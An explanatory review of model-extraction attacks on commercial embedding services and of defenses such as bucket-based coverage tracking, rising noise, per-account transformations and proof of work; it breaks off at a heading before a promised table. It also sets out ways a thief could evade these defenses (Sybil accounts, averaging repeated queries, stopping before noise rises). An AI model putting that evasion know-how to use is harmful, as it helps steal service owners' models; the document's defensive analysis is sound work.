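# Defenses for Embedding Services: Tracking Coverage, Transforming Outputs per User and Charging Proof of Work

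## How can an encoder be copied through the service that sells it?

An encoder is a machine-learning model that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers called the input's embedding. Developers train encoders, mostly on unlabeled data, to give inputs with related content nearby vectors. The set of all vectors an encoder can return is its embedding space. OpenAI, Cohere and Clarifai run embedding services, which return embeddings of customers' inputs for a small fee. The encoder stays on the company's servers, but anyone who collects enough inputs together with their embeddings can train a copy of it. This attack is called model extraction or model stealing.

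OpenAI's developer guide *Vector embeddings* describes what customers do with the vectors. For search, they embed a query and every document, then return the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026), closeness usually means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which ranges from −1 to 1 and ignores their lengths. For classification, customers train a small model on top of the embeddings. For clustering, they group the vectors. In the guide's example of a thousand Amazon food reviews, one group was about dog food and another was mostly complaints. A dollar buys embeddings for about 9,600 pages of text from text-embedding-3-large, which returns 3,072 numbers per input by default.

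Each such job is a downstream task, and researchers judge an encoder by how well its embeddings serve tasks it was not trained for. The standard test is the linear probe, in which the tester freezes the encoder, embeds a labeled dataset, and trains a single linear layer to predict the labels from the embeddings. A linear layer can do little by itself, so high accuracy on held-out examples means that the embeddings already separate the classes. SimSiam, which appears again below, is an image encoder trained on the ImageNet photo collection that returns 2,048 numbers per image. A linear probe on its embeddings gets 90.41% accuracy on CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, where guessing would get 10%.

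### The extraction attack

The attacker begins with a pile of inputs, which need no labels and need not resemble the encoder's training data. He sends each input to the service once and stores the answer. Then he trains a surrogate encoder, his own model, to return the same vectors. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *StolenEncoder*, write the basic objective as

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}} d\big(f_t(x), f_s(x)\big)$$

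where *D* is the set of inputs, *f*ₜ the target encoder, *f*ₛ the surrogate and *d* a distance between vectors. In effect the stored embeddings play the part that labels play in ordinary supervised training.

Copying an encoder this way works badly with few inputs. Querying the service again with flipped and recolored versions of each image helps, but it multiplies the bill. Liu and colleagues found that the attacker can instead reuse the stored embedding of each image as the target for all its altered versions, because common training methods make an encoder return nearly the same vector for each of them. They tested this on an encoder trained on CIFAR10, with traffic-sign recognition as the downstream task. A surrogate trained without altered images reached 51.50% accuracy. Paying for an embedding of every altered image raised accuracy to 79.11% but took 252,500 queries. Reusing the stored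 embeddings gave 79.17% with 2,500 queries, compared with 80.67% for the original encoder.

Other work changes the training objective. Sha, He and colleagues, in *Can't Steal?*, use a contrastive method that pulls the surrogate's vector for an image toward the original's vector for that image and pushes it away from the vectors of other images. In one test, the surrogate's predictions agreed with the original's 84.1% of the time, up from 47.9% with plain matching. But Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024), in *Can't Hide Behind the API*, copied commercial text encoders and got better results by aligning the directions of the two vectors than with the contrastive method, though they tried only two settings of it.

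Both groups attacked live commercial products. Liu and colleagues sent 5,000 images to Clarifai's paid service, for 16 dollars, to copy its encoder. On handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and traffic signs, classifiers built on the copy scored 95 to 102 percent as high as classifiers built on the original. These are easy tasks, so the results are weak evidence about harder ones. Tamber and colleagues copied text-embedding-3-large, which OpenAI's *text-embedding-3-large* page lists as the company's most capable embedding model. They bought embeddings of about 8.7 million search queries and passages for roughly 88 dollars, then spent about 198 dollars on rented computing to train a surrogate that started from the openly available language model BERT, for a total of under 300 dollars. On search tests close to the training data, the copy scored 68.8 on a 100-point ranking measure, against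 71.7 for the original. The gap was wider on a benchmark spanning other subjects, where the copy scored 46.7 against 52.5.

An attacker who sends more queries gets a copy that performs closer to the original. *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues, 2022) tested this on an ImageNet encoder that scored 90.33% on CIFAR10 with a probe. A copy made with 50,000 ImageNet queries scored 65.2%, and one made with 250,000 scored 80.0%.

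### Why an embedding is worth more to a thief than a label

A service that sorts images into ten classes returns one of ten labels, which carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information. An embedding service returns 2,048 numbers for the same image, and the surrogate can be trained to match each of them. A label shows only where the image falls relative to one task's boundaries, while an embedding also holds features that matter for tasks the thief has not yet considered.

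Dziedzic and colleagues stole one CIFAR10 model in two ways, through its embeddings and through the labels of a classifier built on it. On CIFAR10, probes on the copies scored 75.5% for embeddings and 66.9% for labels. On house numbers, which the classifier was not built to recognize, they scored 69.6% and 38.1%. A thief without good data also loses much less when the service returns embeddings instead of labels. When Sha and colleagues queried a model with images like its training data, the copy's agreement with the original was 0.785 through embeddings and 0.712 through predicted labels. With unrelated images, it fell to 0.507 and 0.192.

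### The thief and the customer

Any defense needs a way to tell thieves from customers, and query volume is a poor one. Liu and colleagues spent $931.60 training and testing classifiers for their four tasks through Clarifai's service, which at Clarifai's price means about 291,000 queries. This legitimate use took about 58 times as many queries as stealing the encoder, which needed 5,000.

A single query also reveals little about whether someone is copying the encoder, because an embedding service must accept nearly any photograph or sentence and a thief can use ordinary ones. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), which concerns language-model services, makes the general point that each extraction query looks plausible and the suspicious signal builds up only over many requests.

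*Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) proposes a different way to tell customers from thieves, and the defenses that follow rely on it. A customer has one downstream task, so their inputs are similar and their embeddings occupy a small region of the embedding space. A thief wants to copy the encoder's whole function, so they must collect embeddings from all over the space. The threat model lets the thief send any inputs in any order and receive full vectors, but gives them no access to the encoder's internals.

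Results from Dziedzic and colleagues partly support the assumption that a thief must send widely varied queries. They stole the ImageNet encoder with 50,000 CIFAR10 images and, separately, with 50,000 ImageNet images. With a contrastive objective, the more varied ImageNet queries gave the better copy on all five test tasks. With squared-error matching, the copy made from CIFAR10 queries scored 75.7% on CIFAR10, while the copy made from ImageNet queries scored 51.0%. The CIFAR10-query copy scored only 27.3% on STL10, another set of everyday images. A thief who wants only one task can therefore send the same queries as a customer for that task, and a rule based on how widely queries vary will not detect the theft. Such a rule can protect the encoder's general usefulness, which is what the company spent its money on, but it leaves single tasks exposed.

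### Stopping a copy or recognizing one

Many defenses for encoders help the owner prove afterwards that a suspect model is a copy, without interfering with the copying itself. Dziedzic and colleagues tried a watermark in which the owner trains the encoder so that its embeddings reveal whether an input image has been rotated by less or more than 180 degrees. Surrogates also learn this property, while an independently trained encoder does no better than chance at distinguishing the two cases. *From Essence to Defense* (2025) presents a more recent watermarking scheme for embedding services.

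Dziedzic and colleagues thought these after-the-fact methods the most promising available. A year later, Dubiński and colleagues, including Dziedzic, argued that they come too late because the thief already has a copy. This seems right for many thieves. A watermark helps only if the owner finds the copy and can query it, and a company that uses a stolen encoder only for internal search never exposes it. Defenses that act during the attack do not depend on finding the copy, but they are harder to get right because they must make the outputs less useful to the thief while keeping them good for the customer.

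### Why equal noise fails

The simplest way to degrade a service's outputs is to add random noise to every embedding it returns. Dubiński and colleagues tested this as their baseline, using Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation σ for every user. The customer trained a CIFAR10 probe on the noisy embeddings, while the thief sent 50,000 ImageNet images and trained a surrogate encoder on the noisy results.

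| Noise added for everyone | Customer's accuracy on CIFAR10 | Accuracy of the thief's copy on CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 90.41% | 65.2% |
| σ = 0.1 | 90.20% | 64.92% |
| σ = 10 | 65.11% | 36.32% |

The smaller amount of noise has little effect on either the thief or the customer. The larger amount lowers the thief's accuracy by 29 points and the customer's by 25, and few customers would pay for embeddings that degraded. The two amounts differ by a factor of a hundred, so the table doesn't show whether one in between would work better. The result for σ = 10 also conflicts with another passage in the same paper, where customers' accuracy falls to chance at about σ = 0.5.

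There is a general reason, though, to expect little from any dose. Suppose the thief trains with squared error and the noise ε is independent for each query, with mean zero. For an embedding of *n* numbers, his expected loss on an input is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f_t(x)+\varepsilon-f_s(x)\|^2=\|f_t(x)-f_s(x)\|^2+n\sigma^2$$

The noise adds a constant that does not depend on the surrogate, so the best surrogate stays the same. It only slows the thief down, because he needs more queries to average it out. The customer cannot average in the same way when he has to classify one particular image from one noisy vector.

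Liu and colleagues' tests of cruder distortions, applied to every user, support this. When the service rounded each number to one decimal, accuracy on traffic signs for customers of an encoder trained on STL10 fell from 74.97% to 66.25%, while the accuracy of the thief's copy rose from 74.57% to 75.10%. When the service kept only the ten largest of 512 numbers and set the rest to zero, accuracy fell to 48.67% for customers and 63.44% for the copy. Dziedzic and colleagues report a more favorable result, a loss of up to 10% for the copy and 1% to 2% for customers, but against a thief who did not adapt. *BESA* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a thief who does adapt can recover part of the signal.

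A company wants to degrade the thief's outputs heavily and the customer's hardly at all. In the table's set-up, Dubiński and colleagues' own defense left the customer at 90.24% and the thief's copy at 35.72% by treating accounts differently according to the outputs each had already received.

A thief can try to get around any rule of that kind by opening Sybil accounts, which are multiple accounts run by one party posing as different customers. If the penalty grows with what a single account has seen, the thief can split the work evenly among ten accounts so that each looks like a modest customer. Dziedzic and colleagues had already met this problem with a detector that looks for altered versions of one image in an account's history. If the thief sends the versions from different accounts, the service has to compare histories across accounts.

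Three defenses are meant to work under these conditions. The first tracks each account's coverage, the estimated fraction of the embedding space that its answers have reached, and adds more noise as coverage grows. The service estimates coverage by counting which cells of the space the answers fall into. The second applies a secret function, different for each account, to every embedding before the service returns it, so that answers gathered through several accounts are inconsistent with one another. The third, proof of work, makes the account holder's computer solve a puzzle before the service releases an answer. The puzzle takes a lot of computation to solve but little to check.

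## How does a service measure how much of the space an account has seen?

An account's coverage is the fraction of the embedding space's cells, called buckets, that its embeddings have fallen into. It is hard to define the buckets so that a customer with one task reaches few of them while a thief reaches many.

### Sorting embeddings into buckets

Locality-sensitive hashing tends to put nearby vectors in the same bucket. Ordinary hash functions assign buckets in a way that looks random, so even nearly identical vectors usually end up in unrelated ones. Dubiński and colleagues use a definition with a distance *T*, a factor *f* greater than 1, and two probabilities, *P*₁ and a much smaller *P*₂. Two vectors within distance *T* must share a bucket with probability at least *P*₁, and two vectors at least *fT* apart may share one with probability at most *P*₂. The definition sets no requirement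 for pairs in between.

Dubiński and colleagues build their buckets with random projections. In the usual version of this method, the service draws a few random vectors once and keeps them. It takes the dot product of each embedding with every vector and records 1 if the result is positive and 0 otherwise. Each vector defines a plane through the origin, and the digit records which side of the plane the embedding is on. The string of digits identifies the bucket.

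Suppose embeddings have only three numbers and the service has drawn the vectors (1, 0, −1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1). Three binary digits give eight possible buckets, from 000 to 111.

| Input | Embedding | Dot products | Bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat photo | (2, 1, 1) | 1, 2, 2 | 111 |
| second cat photo | (2, 1, 1.5) | 0.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 111 |
| third cat photo | (2, 1, 2.1) | −0.1, 3.1, 3.1 | 011 |
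| truck photo | (−1, 2, 1) | −2, 3, −2 | 010 |

An account that has sent these four photographs has touched three of the eight buckets, so its coverage is 37.5%. The third cat is close to the other two but lies just across a plane from them. Errors of this kind are unavoidable, and their frequency is easy to work out. A random plane separates two vectors at an angle of θ degrees with probability θ/180, so with *k* projections the two share a bucket with probability

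$$\left(1-\frac{\theta}{180^\circ}\right)^{k}$$

Dubiński and colleagues use twelve projections, which give 2¹² = 4,096 buckets. The chance that two embeddings share a bucket is about 50% if they are 10 degrees apart, about 11% at 30 degrees and 1 in 4,096 at 90 degrees.

For each account, the service keeps a table with one yes-or-no entry per bucket, which takes 512 bytes. After computing an embedding, it marks that embedding's bucket if it isn't already marked, then counts the marked buckets.

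### How full the table gets

It helps to know how fast the table would fill if an account's embeddings were spread evenly over all the buckets. A single query then misses a given bucket with probability 1 − 1/4096, and *n* independent queries all miss it with that probability raised to the power *n*. The expected filled fraction is therefore

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{4096}\right)^{n}$$

This comes to 63% at 4,096 queries and 91% at 10,000. At 50,000 the table is effectively full, since the expected number of empty buckets is about 0.02.

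Real images fill the buckets much more slowly than evenly spread queries would. Dubiński and colleagues sent the SimSiam encoder 50,000 queries from each of several downstream datasets, including clothing, house numbers and CIFAR10, and each dataset filled less than 30% of the buckets. ImageNet photographs filled about 80%, but only after around 100,000 queries. By the formula, about 1,460 evenly spread queries would fill 30% of the buckets, and about 6,600 would fill 80%. A customer with one downstream task therefore covers much less of the space than a thief sending ImageNet photographs, but even the thief's embeddings are unevenly spread.

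Coverage has a clear advantage over counting queries, because the coverage curves flatten. If a customer sends ten times as many pictures of clothing, most of the new embeddings land in buckets that his earlier pictures already occupied. Thieves also stand out early, since the curves for ImageNet and the narrow datasets separate while the number of queries is still low.

Other datasets fill roughly as much of the table as one would expect. Images from LAION-5B, a huge collection from the web, fill about as much as ImageNet does. ImageNet's pictures of 118 dog breeds fill more than CIFAR10 and less than the full ImageNet. But a dataset can be narrow for one encoder and broad for another. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the measurement on an encoder trained only on CIFAR10, CIFAR10 was among the datasets that filled the most buckets. A company selling a small encoder would have to expect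 its customers to bring simpler tasks than CIFAR10.

### How many buckets

Dubiński and colleagues chose 4,096 buckets by trying other table sizes. With 256 buckets, about 50,000 ImageNet queries filled the whole table. The eight projections that produce 256 buckets cut the space into such large pieces that even simple tasks fill many of them. Once the table is full, the service cannot tell an account that has sent 50,000 queries from one that has sent five million.

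With 16,384 buckets, no dataset filled more than 40%. A shortage of queries does not explain this, because according to the formula, 100,000 evenly spread queries would fill 99.8% of the table. Most of the buckets stay empty because they cover directions in which the encoder places few images or none. Dubiński and colleagues took the 40% ceiling as a sign that the table was too large, but that alone isn't a convincing reason, since the company could treat 30% as high coverage.

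Their other reason is better. If buckets are small enough, every query falls into a new one, and coverage becomes a count of queries. But 16,384 buckets do not seem to be near that point. If 100,000 queries fell into forty percent of them, or about 6,550, each of those buckets would still hold about 15 queries on average. The table needs to keep the customers' curves far from the thief's curve, and a somewhat larger one might have done that as well.

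### Buckets against distances

Dubiński and colleagues also considered measuring spread by adding up the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between every pair of embeddings an account has received. A larger total suggests that the account is exploring the space rather than working on one task. They rejected this method because it takes too much computation. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of queries, so an account with 50,000 queries has about 1.25 billion pairs. Hashing takes the same small amount of work for every query, and its table never grows.

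The cost objection is weaker than it looks. If the service scales every embedding to length 1, the average cosine distance over all pairs equals

$$1-\left\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i\right\|^2$$

where *u*ᵢ are the scaled embeddings and the average includes each embedding paired with itself. The service only has to keep a running sum, which is one vector per account. The better objection is that average distance is a poor measure of coverage. An account whose embeddings form ten tight clusters at right angles to one another has an average distance of 0.9, close to the value of 1 for directions scattered evenly over the whole space. With buckets, the same account would mark a small fraction of the table.

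### Earlier monitors of query streams

Scoring an account by how much of a model it has explored is an older idea than embedding services. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017) describes a monitor for decision trees, which classify an input by testing its features one at a time until they reach an endpoint called a leaf. For each account and leaf, the monitor records the smallest and largest value of every feature among the queries that ended there. These limits define a box. For each class, the monitor adds up the volumes of the account's boxes and divides by the volume the class occupies. It then averages the results over all classes, weighted by how common each class is, to give the account's extraction status as a percentage.

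For their second measure, which needs no volumes, the monitor trains its own decision tree on everything an account has sent and received, then tests it on a validation set supplied by the model's owner. The score is the tree's information gain, the amount by which sorting the examples reduces uncertainty about their classes, as a percentage of the gain that the owner's tree achieves. This comes closer to what the owner wants to know, because it estimates what the account could have learned, but the monitor has to store every query and retrain the tree.

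Kesarwani and colleagues also looked for accounts working together. Checking every group of five among a thousand accounts would take more than eight trillion checks, so their monitor starts with the account that has learned the most and keeps adding whichever account raises the group's extraction status most. This takes about 5,000 checks. In one test, ten accounts attacked a decision tree at the same time with 1,000 queries each. The monitor measured an extraction status of 28% for the best single account, 51% for three accounts and 69% for five.

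The joint figure estimates what a group would know if its members shared their answers, but it does not show that they are sharing them. Five honest customers with different tasks would also score higher together than separately, and the tests included no honest customers. A service with bucket tables could get the same joint figure with very little computation by combining the marks from several tables, but the result would be just as ambiguous.

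The boxes do not work for embeddings. If an account's queries span 90% of the range of each of 2,048 numbers, its box holds 0.9²⁰⁴⁸ of the volume, which is less than one part in 10⁹³. Counting cells avoids this problem. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) raised a similar objection for high-dimensional inputs and neural networks. They added that Kesarwani and colleagues had not measured false alarms, which might be common because an honest client can explore a large area. The concern about false alarms applies to any coverage measure.

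Juuti and colleagues instead looked at the spacing of an account's queries. For each new input, their detector measures the distance to the nearest earlier input that the model put in the same class. They expected these distances to follow a roughly normal, bell-shaped distribution for an honest client and to cluster for an attacker who generates inputs by making small, fixed changes to earlier ones. After 100 queries, the detector starts computing the Shapiro-Wilk statistic, which is near 1 for normally distributed values, and raises an alarm when the statistic drops below a threshold. Tested on a classifier of handwritten digits, it detected two attacks of this type within 140 queries and a third, which began with random inputs, after 5,560, with no false alarms.

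Juuti and colleagues estimated that a thief could hide an attack from the detector by padding the stream with dummy queries chosen to restore the bell shape, but that this would take three to ten times as many extra queries. They also acknowledged that a thief with enough accounts could avoid detection. The detector stores inputs, so its records took 1 to 30 megabytes per client.

A more basic problem for embedding services is that thieves can use ordinary photographs. This detector uses the spacing of the inputs as a clue to how the thief made them, so existing pictures give it little evidence. *D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested it against thieves who queried image classifiers with real pictures from another dataset. The test measured the area under the ROC curve, where 100% means perfect separation of honest and malicious accounts and 50% means guessing. The detector scored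 41.80% when the thief used CIFAR100, a dataset similar to CIFAR10 but with a hundred classes, to copy a CIFAR10 classifier, and 50% when the thief used handwritten digits to copy a clothing classifier. It did well in some other pairings, including 97.50% when the thief sent indoor scenes to a flower classifier.

### Counting communities in a graph

*ADAGE* (Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic, 2026) adapts the coverage idea to graph neural networks. These models take a graph, such as papers linked by citations, and compute an embedding for each node from its own features and those of its neighbors. The service may return the embedding, a predicted class, or a two-dimensional projection for plotting.

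The training graph offers a natural replacement for random buckets. Graphs usually contain communities, groups of nodes with more links among themselves than to the rest. Before the service opens, the owner runs a standard algorithm, the Louvain method, to find the communities in the training graph, and computes the center of each one in the embedding space. When a query arrives, the service does the following:

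1. It computes the embedding of the queried node.
2. It measures the Euclidean distance from that embedding to every community's center and picks the nearest.
3. It adds that community to the set the account has touched.
4. It divides the size of the set by the number of communities, and sets the strength of the noise, or the chance of a wrong label, accordingly.

On a graph divided into 300 communities, this added 1% to 3.4% to the running time. Random planes may split a cluster of related nodes, while the communities follow groupings in the data.

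Xu and colleagues tested the method on six public datasets with between 3,025 and 34,493 nodes. Four are networks of academic papers, one links products that people buy together, and one links physicists. The thief queried 7.5% of each graph's nodes. The table gives results for the graph attention network (GAT), one of the four kinds of model they tried, when the service returns embeddings. The last column covers customers whose task lies within one community, for three communities chosen at random.

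| Dataset | Original model | Copy, no defense | Copy, with defense | Customers, with defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 90.04% | 87.26% | 31.96% | 87.32–88.87% |
| DBLP | 76.29% | 75.87% | 22.51% | 74.23–75.65% |
| Pubmed | 83.11% | 83.62% | 23.34% | 82.51–83.38% |
| Citeseer | 81.89% | 82.06% | 14.47% | 80.80–82.61% |
| Amazon | 91.38% | 80.41% | 13.39% | 90.08–92.58% |
| Coauthor | 94.21% | 93.75% | 39.36% | 91.25–93.22% |

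ACM has only three classes, so a copy with 31.96% accuracy is no better than guessing.

The count is also least reliable on ACM. The thief sent about 226 queries, and the owner had divided the graph into 300 communities. With fewer queries than communities, coverage is close to a count of queries, which is the failure that Dubiński and colleagues warned about. Around 150 evenly spread queries would reach 40%, the level at which Xu and colleagues set the full penalty for ACM. The results for DBLP and Coauthor are better evidence because the thief sent roughly nine queries per community, so the count could reflect how varied the queries were. The copies still came out at 22.51% and 39.36%.

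Some customers work across several communities, so Xu and colleagues tested customers whose tasks covered one, three or five communities on ACM. For the GAT returning embeddings, accuracy was 87.94% with one community, 86.85% with three and 85.84% with five. Across all the models and kinds of output, the largest drop between one community and five was 4.6 points. They did not test customers with a wider range because they considered such customers rare.

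They then tried three attackers who know about the defense, again on ACM with the GAT. One repeats every query and averages the answers to cancel the noise. Repeating a query does not raise coverage, because its community is already in the set, but averaging helped little below 200 repeats. With 2,000 repeats of each query, the copy built from embeddings was still about 14 points less accurate than a copy of the undefended model. Xu and colleagues note that the service could also return the same noise for the same input, which would make averaging useless.

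Another attacker knows the communities and picks most of its queries from a single one. With perfect knowledge of the training graph, it made a copy with 55.17% accuracy, above the ordinary attacker's 31.96% but far below 87.26%. This attacker gets a lighter penalty, but its narrower data also makes the copy worse, regardless of the noise.

The first two attackers each use one account, but the third uses several. The service counts communities separately for each account, so the count gives no protection here, and Xu and colleagues rely on per-user transformations instead. They measured how well an attacker with two accounts could undo the transformations, then built copies using 2 to 20 accounts, with the attacker querying 80% of its nodes instead of 25%. Accuracy rose from 53.82% with two accounts to 70.71% with twenty. Xu and colleagues argue that the computation involved makes this attack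 pointless, but the copy is much better than one made with a single account.

### What the count leaves out

A bucket with one embedding adds as much to coverage as a bucket with ten thousand, but a thief gains from every embedding, including those in buckets he has already marked. In the measurements above, an account that sends 100,000 ImageNet queries fills 80% of the table, the same share as an account that sends about 6,600 evenly spread queries. The first account has about 15 times as many training examples as the second.

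Xu and colleagues describe a richer count that would see the difference, though their defense does not use it. Each community *i* gets a score between 0 and 1,

$$u_i = 1-\exp\left(-\gamma\,\frac{q_i}{|C_i|}\right)$$

where *q*ᵢ is the number of queries that fell into the community, |*C*ᵢ| is its size, and γ sets how fast the score rises. Coverage is then an average of these scores that gives more weight to large or densely linked communities. A single stray query would hardly count, which should also help honest customers with a few odd inputs. For buckets the service would have to store a number per bucket in place of a mark, or about 16 kilobytes per account.

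Mei and colleagues track density differently. Their detector keeps a short window of each account's latest queries, computes the mean and covariance of the queries' internal features for each predicted class, and compares these with the same statistics for the training data. With windows of 16 or 32 queries, it scored above 98% in every pairing they tried, including those on which the spacing test failed. But it relies on honest users' inputs resembling the training data more than a thief's do, and for an embedding service the opposite is often true. For example, a customer might send house numbers to an encoder trained on ImageNet, while a thief sends photographs much like ImageNet's.

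The count also doesn't measure how much a thief learns from each answer. Some embeddings improve the surrogate a great deal, while others only repeat what it can already predict, so two thieves with the same coverage may end up with copies of quite different quality. Kesarwani and colleagues addressed this directly in their second measure by training a copy of their own. Doing the same for every account of an embedding service would mean training thousands of surrogate encoders. The proof-of-work defense instead estimates the leakage from each query's privacy cost, which takes less computation.

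The largest gap in the evidence for buckets is the lack of tests on text encoders. Dubiński and colleagues measured coverage only on three image encoders, although the commercial embeddings of OpenAI and Cohere are largely for text. They adjusted the settings by hand, and the settings differ even between two image encoders trained on ImageNet. The coverage level they penalize heavily is 80% for SimSiam and 60% for DINO.

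Text encoders differ in anisotropy, the tendency of their embeddings to crowd around certain directions, and this affects how many buckets an account fills. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026), a paper on attacks on search databases, reports that anisotropy differs about twelvefold among five text encoders. If an encoder gives two unrelated passages a cosine similarity of 0.7, their embeddings are about 46 degrees apart and fall in the same one of the 4,096 buckets with probability 3%, which is 123 times the probability for vectors at right angles. With such an encoder, both customers and thieves would fill only a small part of the table, and a threshold of 80% might never catch anyone. Subtracting the average embedding before hashing would probably help, but a company would still need to measure its own customers' coverage before choosing a threshold.

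## What happens to an account that explores too much, and who else is caught?

Once the service has estimated an account's coverage, it needs a rule for how much to degrade the next answer. This rule is the cost function. The one that Dubiński and colleagues use adds independent Gaussian noise to each number in the embedding, with a standard deviation σ that grows with coverage *c*:

$$\sigma=\lambda\left(e^{\ln(\alpha/\lambda)\cdot c/\beta}-1\right)$$

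The company chooses three constants:

- β is the coverage that the company considers too high.
- α is the noise it wants an account to receive at that coverage.
- λ is a small number that keeps the curve flat until then. The smaller it is, the later and more steeply the noise rises.

Because of the −1, a new account with no coverage gets no noise. At *c* = β the exponential equals α/λ, so σ is α − λ, which is practically α. A company that wants σ = 5 at 90% coverage sets α = 5 and β = 0.9.

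For the SimSiam encoder, Dubiński and colleagues set λ = 10⁻⁶, α = 1 and β = 0.8. The ratio α/λ is then one million, and its natural logarithm is 13.8. At 30% coverage the exponent is 13.8 × 0.3/0.8, or 5.2, the exponential is about 178, and σ is about 0.0002. Other levels of coverage give:

| Coverage | Noise σ |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.000005 |
| 30% | 0.0002 |
| 50% | 0.006 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 70% | 0.18 |
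| 76% | 0.5 |
| 80% | 1 |

Each additional ten percentage points of coverage multiplies the noise by about 5.6. The customers in Dubiński and colleagues' tests, with coverage below 30%, never get noise above 0.0002.

Dubiński and colleagues chose 80%, well above those customers, to leave room for customers with harder tasks. They chose α = 1 because they had seen customers' accuracy fall to 10%, the level of guessing, at about σ = 0.5. They also describe 1 as the largest noise under these settings, but the formula keeps rising past β and gives about 32 at full coverage. A service that follows their description would have to cap the noise at α.

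The effect of a given σ depends on the magnitude of the embeddings it disturbs. DINO's embeddings are about a thousand times as large as SimSiam's, so α was raised to 1,000 for DINO.

The noise in each answer depends on the account's coverage at that moment, and the service cannot take back earlier answers. A thief therefore keeps the almost clean embeddings collected before the steep part of the curve, however much noise the service adds later.

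### One thief with one account

Dubiński and colleagues tested the whole defense on a thief who sends 50,000 or 100,000 ImageNet photographs, or 100,000 pictures from LAION-5B, through a single account. The thief trains a surrogate with a contrastive objective, and linear probes measure it on four downstream tasks. The customers in the comparison send all the data for their own task and train a probe on the embeddings they receive. These are the results for SimSiam, in percent:

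| | CIFAR10 | STL10 | House numbers | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, no defense | 90.41 | 95.08 | 75.47 | 91.22 |
| Customer, with defense | 90.24 | 95.05 | 74.96 | 91.70 |
| Copy, 50,000 ImageNet queries, no defense | 65.20 | 64.90 | 63.10 | 88.50 |
| Copy, 50,000 ImageNet queries, with defense | 35.72 | 31.54 | 19.74 | 70.01 |
| Copy, 100,000 ImageNet queries, no defense | 68.10 | 63.10 | 61.50 | 89.00 |
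| Copy, 100,000 ImageNet queries, with defense | 12.01 | 13.94 | 19.96 | 69.63 |
| Copy, 100,000 LAION queries, no defense | 64.92 | 62.51 | 59.02 | 84.54 |
| Copy, 100,000 LAION queries, with defense | 40.96 | 40.69 | 34.43 | 72.92 |

The copy made with 100,000 ImageNet queries does little better than guessing on CIFAR10. On house numbers, it scores about the same as a classifier that always answers "1", the most common digit. It scores 70% on pictures of clothing, while a linear classifier working on the raw pixels scores over 80%.

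The customer loses 0.17 points on CIFAR10, probably none of it because of the noise. The defense also applies a secret transformation to each account's embeddings. When Dubiński and colleagues applied the same kind of transformation without noise, the customer scored 90.24%, the same as under the full defense.

The results for DINO are similar. On CIFAR10, the customer's accuracy fell from 94.51% to 94.25%. The copy's accuracy fell from 67.92% to 42.02% with 50,000 queries, and from 75.07% to 19.27% with 100,000. The customer's largest loss was one percentage point, on house numbers.

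Under the defense, the LAION thief's copy lost an average of 20 points over the four tasks, while the copy made with the same number of ImageNet queries lost 42. Both collections cover much of the space, but noise rises so steeply at that level of coverage that a modest difference in coverage has a large effect. If LAION pictures filled 70% of the buckets and ImageNet photographs filled 80%, the LAION thief's last answers would carry less than a fifth as much noise as the ImageNet thief's.

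### Does the noise explain the damage?

Dubiński and colleagues' results with constant noise conflict with their calibration of the cost function. Customers still reached 65% accuracy on CIFAR10 with noise of σ = 10 on every answer, which is impossible if σ = 0.5 already reduces them to guessing.

The thief's results have the same problem. Constant noise of σ = 10 on 50,000 answers brought the accuracy of his CIFAR10 copy down to 36.32%. Under the cost function, 50,000 ImageNet queries leave an account short of 80% coverage, so σ was below 1 for every answer and probably far below 1 for most. Yet the copy was slightly worse, at 35.72%. With 100,000 queries, the noise reached about 1 only near the end, and the copy fell to 12.01%. The thief's copy was therefore much worse than under constant noise, even though he received twice as many answers with at most a tenth of the noise.

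The two experiments may have measured σ on different scales, for example because one rescaled the embeddings before adding the noise, and this would explain both conflicts. If a constant σ of 10 corresponds to about 0.3 on the cost function's scale, customers' 65% accuracy at that level is consistent with accuracy falling to guessing at 0.5. The damage to the thief's copies would also fit. The harmless constant noise of 0.1 would correspond to about 0.003.

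The secret transformation may also cause some of the drop from 65.2% to 35.72%. Dubiński and colleagues checked that it does not hurt customers, but they did not test a thief who faces the transformation without the noise. Their transformations for this test were affine, meaning they multiply each embedding by a matrix and add a fixed vector. The contrastive objective compares the directions of vectors, and an affine transformation changes directions, so a surrogate trained on transformed embeddings may learn less from them. A run with the transformation alone would show how much of the drop is due to the noise.

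A company that adopted this defense would have to measure how much noise ruins its own embeddings, with the same scaling its service uses, rather than simply reuse α = 1.

### When the thief stops reading

The stolen copy's accuracy on CIFAR10 fell from 35.72% after 50,000 queries to 12.01% after 100,000. Dubiński and colleagues present this as an advantage of the defense, because without it more queries usually help the attacker. But an attacker doesn't have to train on every answer. The service adds noise without knowing how many queries will follow, so the first 50,000 answers carry the same noise in both attacks. An attacker who discards the rest gets a copy with about 36% accuracy and easily avoids the drop to 12%.

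The thief may do better still by stopping earlier. Constant noise of 0.1 barely affected the copy, and with the SimSiam settings the defense's noise reaches 0.1 at 67% coverage. If the constant noise was on a different scale, as suggested above, the defense's noise is harmless only up to about 46% coverage. Either way, he can use every answer he received before that point as if there were no defense. For a thief who notices the noise, the cost function acts as a quota on useful answers, which varied queries use up faster than similar ones.

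The quality of the copy a thief can make within that quota depends on how many ImageNet queries it takes to reach 46% or 67%, and on how well a surrogate trained on that many queries performs. Dubiński and colleagues did not test a thief who stops at the quota, so their tables give only a lower limit on what one account can steal.

The quota hardly affects a thief who wants a single task and sends only that task's pictures, because he stays below 30% coverage.

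### Stricter settings

Dubiński and colleagues repeated the SimSiam experiment with other constants. All the numbers in this table are for CIFAR10.

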